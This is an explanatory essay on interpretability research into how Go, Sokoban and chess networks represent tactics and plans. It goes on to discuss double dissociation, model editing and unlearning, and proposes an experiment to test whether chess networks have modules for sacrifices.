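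Du concludes that Leela Zero judges ladders by simple rules, without playing them out internally. Some channels looked as if they were playing out the ladder, but they had no causal effect on the move. The timing also supports this, because the network seems to reach its judgement about as early as information from the breaker can arrive. However, information travels at most two points per layer, so it covers only about ten points in five layers, which is too few for a breaker on the far side of the board to have affected the numbers at the ladder move. Du also patched the whole grid of channel 118, including the area around the breaker, so the channel might hold little more than the breaker's location, which later layers then use to judge the ladder.

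Channel 118 also handles only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. A convolutional network doesn't automatically process a rotated board the same way as the original, and Leela Zero learned separate mechanisms for the four directions. Two of Du's collaborators found a similar early channel for each of the other three. If each channel handled only its own direction, a test on an equal mix of all four would show an effect of about 20% for channel 118, and the ladder computation would look far more distributed than it is.

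Du's study is a forum post based on artificial positions, and a brief search turned up no later work that traces ladders or any other tactic through a Go network. Two related studies have different aims. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) uses 10,000 annotated games to relate terms that Go players use, including "ladder", to the internal activity of Go networks. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) takes KataGo, a stronger Go program, and divides its estimate of who is winning into contributions from combinations of stones, most of which contain many stones. This identifies which parts of the board matter together, but not which parts of the network combine them.

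### Plans stored square by square in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network in the main studies is a DRC, a recurrent convolutional network with three layers of 32 channels each. It runs through its layers three times before each move and, unlike the chess networks, keeps its internal state from one move to the next. It learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game.

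Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two concepts at each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each can also take the value "never". Probes predicted both concepts far more accurately from the network's state than from the board. A probe that saw only the 32 numbers at a single square of one layer did almost as well as one that also saw the eight surrounding squares, so the network apparently stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

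To test whether the agent follows this plan, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They added the direction that the probes had learned for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the change concerned its own path, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned the path of a box. With random directions of similar size, the averages were 4% to 34%.

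Random directions were too easy a comparison in the study of pins, but they are a more convincing one here because the agent had to take one particular detour and still solve the level. The 200 levels of each type are rotated and reflected versions of 25 levels, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

### How the network extends and drops a path

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a DRC's internal state predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that individual channels hold the plan, so it can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels: 20 for box movement, 10 for agent movement and 29 that combine several directions. In a channel for "box right", a high value at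 a square means that the plan includes pushing a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

The connections between these channels build the plan. In a simplified form, the value $p_d(s)$ of the channel for direction *d* at square *s* changes as follows:

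$$p_d(s) \leftarrow a\,p_d(s-d) + b\,p_d(s+d) - c\sum_{d' \neq d} p_{d'}(s) + e_d(s)$$

The squares just before and after *s* in direction *d* are *s* − *d* and *s* + *d*. The first term extends a path forward from a box, and the second extends one backward from a target. The third makes the directions compete at each square, but only among the short-term channels. The last term starts paths near boxes and targets and is negative at walls. The real network also has gates. Its connections for turning a corner are weaker than those for going straight, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.

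The first two terms also let the network drop a path. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and weakens it until another can replace it. The researchers tested this by making such negative values positive. This kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. In one large level, the change led the network to plan a route through a wall.

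They could also control which of two complete routes the network chose. They placed two partly finished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares unfinished on the longer path and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network apparently chooses the path that connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shortest.

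### Plans in general, spread over many channels

To measure how much the plan depends on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

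These figures suggest that the plan is spread over many channels. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of path channels erased, erasing 37 would cause a loss of 36.1%, not far from the measured value. If a few channels could replace all the others, erasing a random selection would probably do much less damage. But the loss need not be proportional, and some channels could still matter more than others.

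Editing the path channels also changed individual moves. Edits to the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for edits along probe directions. For the agent channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers believe that the probes also rely on channels that correlate with the plan without influencing the move. Editing a few channels that hold only the next action changed it in almost 100% of attempts, but these channels, like the final vectors in a chess network, carry a choice that earlier components have already made.

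None of the channel groups that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled is specific to one manoeuvre. A "box right" channel is involved whether the push leads directly to a target or begins a long detour. The nearest thing to a sacrifice in Sokoban is probably pushing a box off its target so that another can pass, which lowers the reward by one point during training. None of the labelled groups is specifically for this move, although the meaning of 21 channels is unknown. The mechanism also works on larger boards than those used in training. The network learned on 10-by-10 grids and could solve a zigzag level up to size 15, or up to size 25 after the researchers strengthened by 20% the connections that maintain its internal state.

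The same kinds of channels and connections appeared in four more DRCs trained from different random weights, so they aren't specific to one network. The study, published at ICLR in 2026, doesn't explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to a level can change the plan.

Other architectures may also form plans in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a convolutional network without recurrence. *Looped Actor* (2026) describes a newer recurrent network that outperforms the DRC on the same collection of levels with fewer parameters. It also probes this network for the optimal plan, but a probe alone can't show whether a few dedicated channels represent that plan.

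### How far the games can be compared

The table compares these results with the two best-studied cases in chess, including the attention head that Jenner and colleagues found to carry information from later moves to earlier ones.

| | Component | Number that stand out | Test of sufficiency | Control with resembling positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight fork (Maia-3 5M) | Attention head | 1 (L5H5) | No, only removal | Yes: pawn forks and knight moves that fork nothing |
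| Link to a later move (Leela T82) | Attention head | 1 of 360, in some puzzles | No, only disruption | Partly: altered boards, but no comparison of sacrifices with even trades |
| Ladder breaker (Leela Zero) | Channel | 1 of 256, in five layers | Partly: the channel can imitate a breaker | Yes: a board without a ladder |
| Plan (Sokoban DRC) | Channel | None alone; 59 of 96 carry paths | Partly: edits can redirect the agent | No: the controls are other channels and random directions |

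The numbers in the third column can't be compared directly. An attention head moves information between squares, whereas a channel stores it. In the Sokoban network, the closest counterparts of a head are the connections that extend a path, not the path channels. The units also differ in size. A head in Leela T82 produces 2,048 numbers, 32 for each of 64 squares, while a channel in Leela Zero has 361 numbers per layer. Patching one head therefore changes about as many numbers as patching channel 118 in all five layers.

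Ratios within a network are safer to compare. In Maia-3 5M, L5H5 has about twenty times the effect of any other head in its layer on knight forks, and channel 118 has about five times the effect of the next channel on ladders. The ladder result shows that a single component can also dominate outside chess and in a network without attention. No component has been found to dominate in this way in Sokoban, but the measure there is much broader. The fork and ladder experiments measure the score of one move, while the Sokoban experiments measure the share of levels solved, which depends on many pushes in all directions. A single push to the right might depend mainly on one or two of the six "box right" channels, and an average over whole levels would hide this.

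## What the findings imply about modular strategy

A network can depend on a few parts for a tactic without having a module for it. In engineering, a module is a part with one job that someone can repair or replace without disturbing the rest. A researcher can test whether a network has a module for a tactic by splitting that hypothesis into four claims, each of which an experiment could refute.

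| Claim about the part | Experiment | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The tactic needs it | Remove the part | The network plays the tactic as before |
| It suffices, given ordinary inputs | Keep the part's normal output and corrupt the other parts | The tactic's score does not recover |
| It is selective | Remove it where a move only resembles the tactic | That move loses as much support |
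| It can change alone | Weaken, strengthen or retrain it, then test all kinds of play | Other play suffers |

The condition about ordinary inputs is necessary because no head could detect a sacrifice unless earlier layers had encoded where the pieces stand. Independence is a broader requirement than selectivity. A head might be selective, in that it matters for queen sacrifices but not for other queen checks, and still have an unrelated function in endgames. Only a test across all kinds of play would reveal that function.

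A sweep that finds a leading head tests only whether the tactic depends on that head. Head L5H5 in the small Maia-3 passes this test for most knight forks, but it isn't selective. The ladder channel in Leela Zero can reproduce the effect of a ladder breaker, but it responds even when there is no ladder. No component found so far in a chess or Go network has passed all four tests.

### Double dissociation

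Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem with brain damage, because a patient who loses one ability and keeps another may have lost only the harder one. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee, which can prevent running but not walking although both use the knee. Similarly, if a chess network prefers sacrifices to other moves by a smaller margin than it prefers forks, almost any damage might stop it from playing sacrifices before it stops playing forks.

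Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation. In chess, this would mean that removing part A harms sacrifices but not forks, while removing part B harms forks but not sacrifices. Difficulty alone can't explain both results. Real data are rarely so clean, and a weaker pattern can mislead, as in this invented example:

| Part removed | Drop in the sacrifice's logit | Drop in the fork's logit |
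|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Removing part A harms sacrifices more than forks, and removing part B harms forks more than sacrifices. But removing B does more damage to both, so the two parts might supply different amounts of one shared resource, if a small loss of it hurts sacrifices more and a large loss hurts forks more. Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that a single system can produce this pattern. Ruling out that explanation would require showing that removing A harms sacrifices more than removing B does, and that removing B harms forks more than removing A does.

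Even then, the network may have no modules for the two tactics. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a small network that pronounces written words by way of their meaning. The letters activated a pattern of meaning features, and a feedback loop then corrected errors in the pattern. Damage to the connections from the letters mainly harmed abstract words, while damage to the feedback loop mainly harmed concrete words. Real patients show both deficits. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. But every word in the network used both sets of connections. Concrete words benefited more from the feedback because they had more meaning features.

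Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had only two sets of connections. They trained ten versions and damaged ten copies of each at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Both deficits could therefore come from the same set of connections. Damage to the feedback connections led only to deficits in concrete words, so the network still had a partial division of labour.

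Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about what to call a module, since the two sets of connections do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Small networks can also give misleading results, because one unit can contribute so much that it behaves like a module, and removing it can produce dissociations in any direction. These dissociations disappeared when Bullinaria and a colleague used larger networks. Maia-3 5M has only eight heads per layer, so a researcher who finds a double dissociation there should check whether it also appears in the larger versions.

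Bullinaria also found that patterns common in training survive damage better than rare ones, and that this difference can produce a double dissociation in a network without modules. Forks and sacrifices probably occur at different rates in training games, so a fair comparison should match them for frequency as well as difficulty.

### Transistors that stop one video game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried removal experiments on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari console while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. When disabled, 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

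Some transistors were necessary for only one game. If disabling one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stops only *Space Invaders*, the two form a double dissociation. But Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specific to a game. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, and the games happen to depend on different ones. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

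The processor does have modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The experiment didn't reveal them because it sorted the damage by game. Jonas and Kording suggest that having the processor repeat a single operation would have been more informative. The equivalent in chess is to sort positions by features such as which piece moves and which squares it attacks, as well as by tactic.

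The comparison is limited because the processor reads each game's program from memory, while a chess network has no separate program and stores everything it has learned in its weights. Training could therefore give a tactic its own parts, which a game on the Atari chip can't have. The study shows that a part needed for only one of three tested tactics may not be a module for that tactic, but it doesn't rule out such modules.

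### Three ways a network might organise tactics

The effects of removing L5H5 are evidence against the hypothesis that training produces a module for each named tactic. Removing a fork module should harm forks by every piece and leave other moves alone, but removing L5H5 harms ordinary knight moves, and pawn forks survive. Other findings do fit the hypothesis, since one head dominates in knight forks and some features in Maia-3 respond to forks and pins. Dedicated parts could also be useful because forks and sacrifices recur in many games and often decide them.

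A defender of modularity could reply that the module may be a group of features spread over several heads rather than a whole head. This is reasonable, since nobody has tested such a group on different tactics. But it becomes an excuse if defenders respond to every failed test by narrowing the category, from forks to knight forks to knight forks on one side of the board. Researchers can prevent this by naming the category before the test.

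A network might instead have modules for abilities that many tactics share, such as representing how each piece moves, detecting threats and looking ahead, and combine them as the position requires. Removing a module should then harm both the tactics and the ordinary moves that rely on it. The best evidence comes from the piece-movement heads in Leela. Blocking the heads for one piece mainly harms lines that continue with that piece, which is a double dissociation between pieces rather than between tactics. The head L12H12, which links later moves to earlier ones, works in lines with and without mate.

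The main difficulty is that the ingredients don't separate cleanly either. L12H12 shares its function with other heads, and the division depends on which squares the moves use. Jenner and colleagues also chose the piece-movement heads by their attention patterns, so it isn't surprising that blocking them affects the matching piece. That result wasn't guaranteed, though, because a head's attention pattern may have no effect on the move. A modular network could also have backups and some overlap. Nobody has tested these heads across all kinds of play, so we don't know whether they have other functions.

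The third possibility is that the network has many overlapping heuristics. Each raises or lowers the scores of certain moves, and the network plays a sacrifice when enough of them raise its score. The policies that Sandmann and colleagues read from Leela's successive layers often look like this. In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice on g3 that leads to mate on the next move. Before any attention layer acts, the network favours a queen move. It then favours captures in the early layers, a check by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12, all of which lose. The sacrifice comes first only in the final output.

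If a network relies mainly on many heuristics to find sacrifices, no small group of its parts should be enough to find them, and similar positions should depend on different groups. Removing a single attention weight in Leela can ruin a combination, which seems odd under this hypothesis, though one head could carry the results of many heuristics. A more serious problem is that the hypothesis fits almost any result unless its supporters specify how small the individual contributions must be.

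The chess results so far suggest that the network uses shared parts to move information around the board. They also suggest that something closer to competing heuristics decides whether it plays a move it has found, since Leela's last layer often ranks another move above a sacrifice that earlier layers ranked first. One network can work in both ways. The evidence against modules for named tactics is good for knight forks in one small network but thin for sacrifices, which nobody has compared with matched controls. The pathway overlap that Lin and colleagues measured doesn't help show whether such modules exist, because it compares moves, not tactics.

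### Whether the location shows where to edit

A developer who finds a head that sacrifices depend on might try editing it to make the network sacrifice more or less often. Work on language models gives little support for this approach. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts stored in the model GPT-J, such as "Paris is in France". To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's name and restored the original activity a few layers at a time. They then overwrote the fact by editing a single layer.

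The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the fact's measured location raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, where such edits are usually made, success was even slightly lower for facts that seemed to be stored there (a correlation of −0.13). Location could explain little more of the variation because average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Edits almost anywhere in the network can apparently overwrite a fact.

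A successful edit is also unreliable evidence of where a network computes something. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a language model with 1,024 attention heads more truthful. They used probes to choose the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads worked far better than the same edit to random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often worked just as well. For five of 24 heads drawn at random, editing that head alone was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. So making Maia-3 play more sacrifices by adjusting a head wouldn't show that the head normally computes them.

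Location may matter more when the aim is to erase something permanently. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests editing the layers where a model looks up a fact rather than the later layers that extract the answer. If an edit blocks only the later step, the fact stays in the residual stream and another route might recover it.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested the value of locating information in models where they knew which weights stored it. They trained language models to memorise personal details of invented people, and confined the updates to weights they had chosen beforehand. Three existing methods for erasing information hardly distinguished these weights from others. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

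A simple method that was given the correct weights erased the addresses and largely kept the details it was supposed to keep. Further training brought back fewer of the erased addresses than it did with the other methods, although the best existing method resisted such recovery equally well for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues had created a well-defined storage place in these models, but an ordinary chess network may have no such place for sacrifices.

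### Whether one tactic can go without the others

Erasing one tactic from a network seems to do more damage to the others when their representations overlap more. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the effect of such overlap in six language models trained on Wikipedia. For part of the training, they let biology articles update only a few chosen parts of the model, and switched those parts off for some of the other articles. The longer they did this, the more the model's representations of biology differed from those of other subjects.

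They then used three methods to make each model forget biology. For the same amount of biology forgotten, the ordinary model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the models with the best separation under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third. The models lost more knowledge of subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than of distant ones. The training method may have changed other properties of the models, so separation might not be the only cause of the difference.

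Tactics probably overlap more with ordinary play than biology does with other subjects. A queen sacrifice involves the same piece, the same lines of attack and often the same check as many ordinary moves. If the network computes tactics by combining parts it also uses for other moves, deleting those parts to remove sacrifices would weaken much of its other play. A developer might instead be able to suppress sacrifices near the output, where the network compares moves. The network would still find them, though, and further training could make it play them again.

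### Whether a located mechanism predicts the move

Knowing how a network finds a sacrifice isn't enough to predict whether it will play one. Of Leela's forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate. About half of these are mates in two, which Sandmann and colleagues argue should need only one step of reliable look-ahead. A researcher who knew only the look-ahead mechanism would wrongly expect Leela to play these mates.

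A direct test would use the mechanism's activity to predict which sacrifices the network plays in new positions. The prediction would have to be more accurate than one based on simple facts about the move, such as whether it gives check. Otherwise, the mechanism may be real but add little to what a chess player could guess from the board.

### An experiment that could decide the matter for sacrifices

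The positions should vary the piece the player gives up and the purpose of the sacrifice. For example, the player could give up a queen, rook or knight, either to open a line for mate or to draw a defender away from a square, which gives six groups of forced sacrifices. A seventh could contain sacrifices for an attack without a forced gain. Each group needs positions in which the network plays the sacrifice and others in which it doesn't.

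Each sacrifice also needs matched controls. The experimenter could make the same four versions as for Morphy's queen move. Adding equal trades and forks by the same piece would show whether a part of the network handles captures or tactics in general, rather than sacrifices specifically.

The experimenter would use half of the games to choose the candidate parts. For each kind of sacrifice *k*, the experimenter would remove the part with the largest effect, repeat the sweep to reveal any backups, and continue until the sacrifice had lost most of its lead over the best other move. The removed parts would form the group $G_k$. They could be heads, feed-forward layers, features, or the pieces into which a method called parameter decomposition tries to separate the weight matrices.

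The other half of the games shows whether the parts found for one kind of sacrifice matter for another kind, *l*:

$$T_{kl} = \frac{e_l(G_k)}{e_l(G_l)}$$

Here $e_l(G)$ is the average loss of the sacrifice's lead when the experimenter removes all the parts in *G* at once. *T* is 1 if the parts found for *k* matter as much for *l* as the parts found for *l* itself, and 0 if they don't matter for *l* at all. The experimenter then measures the loss in the matched controls and restores $G_k$ alone in a corrupted position to see what fraction *F* of the support returns.

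| Measurement | Modules for named tactics | Shared modules for ingredients | Overlapping heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* between kinds of sacrifice | Near 1 for all pairs | High only where the lines share a piece or a mating pattern | Mostly low, without a clear pattern |
| Matched controls after removal | Hardly affected | Affected as much as the sacrifice if they share the ingredient | Affected to varying degrees |
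| *F* for a small group | High | High only when the group covers all the ingredients | Low, rising slowly as the group grows |
| New training runs | A similar group appears | Similar groups appear for each ingredient | The groups differ from run to run |

A network might also have a separate module for each kind of sacrifice. *T* would then be near 0 between kinds, as it might be for heuristics, but a small group of parts would be enough for each kind, and removing that group would not harm the controls. The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as a small group and a high *F*, for example 5% of the parts providing 80% of the support.

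The experiment should cover all three sizes of Maia-3, with several networks of each size trained from different random weights. Heads with the same number in different training runs don't correspond to each other, so groups of heads have to be compared by their patterns of effects on the different sacrifices and controls. If selectivity appears only in the larger networks, tactic modules may require spare capacity. If it appears only in the smallest, it may be the kind of artefact that Bullinaria found in small networks.

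Training one more network would test whether the method works at all. The experimenter could use the training technique of Wybitul and colleagues to confine what the network learns from queen sacrifices to a few chosen heads, then run the same measurements without using information about which heads were chosen. The measurements should identify those heads. If they don't, failing to find a sacrifice module in an ordinary network would be very weak evidence that it lacks one.
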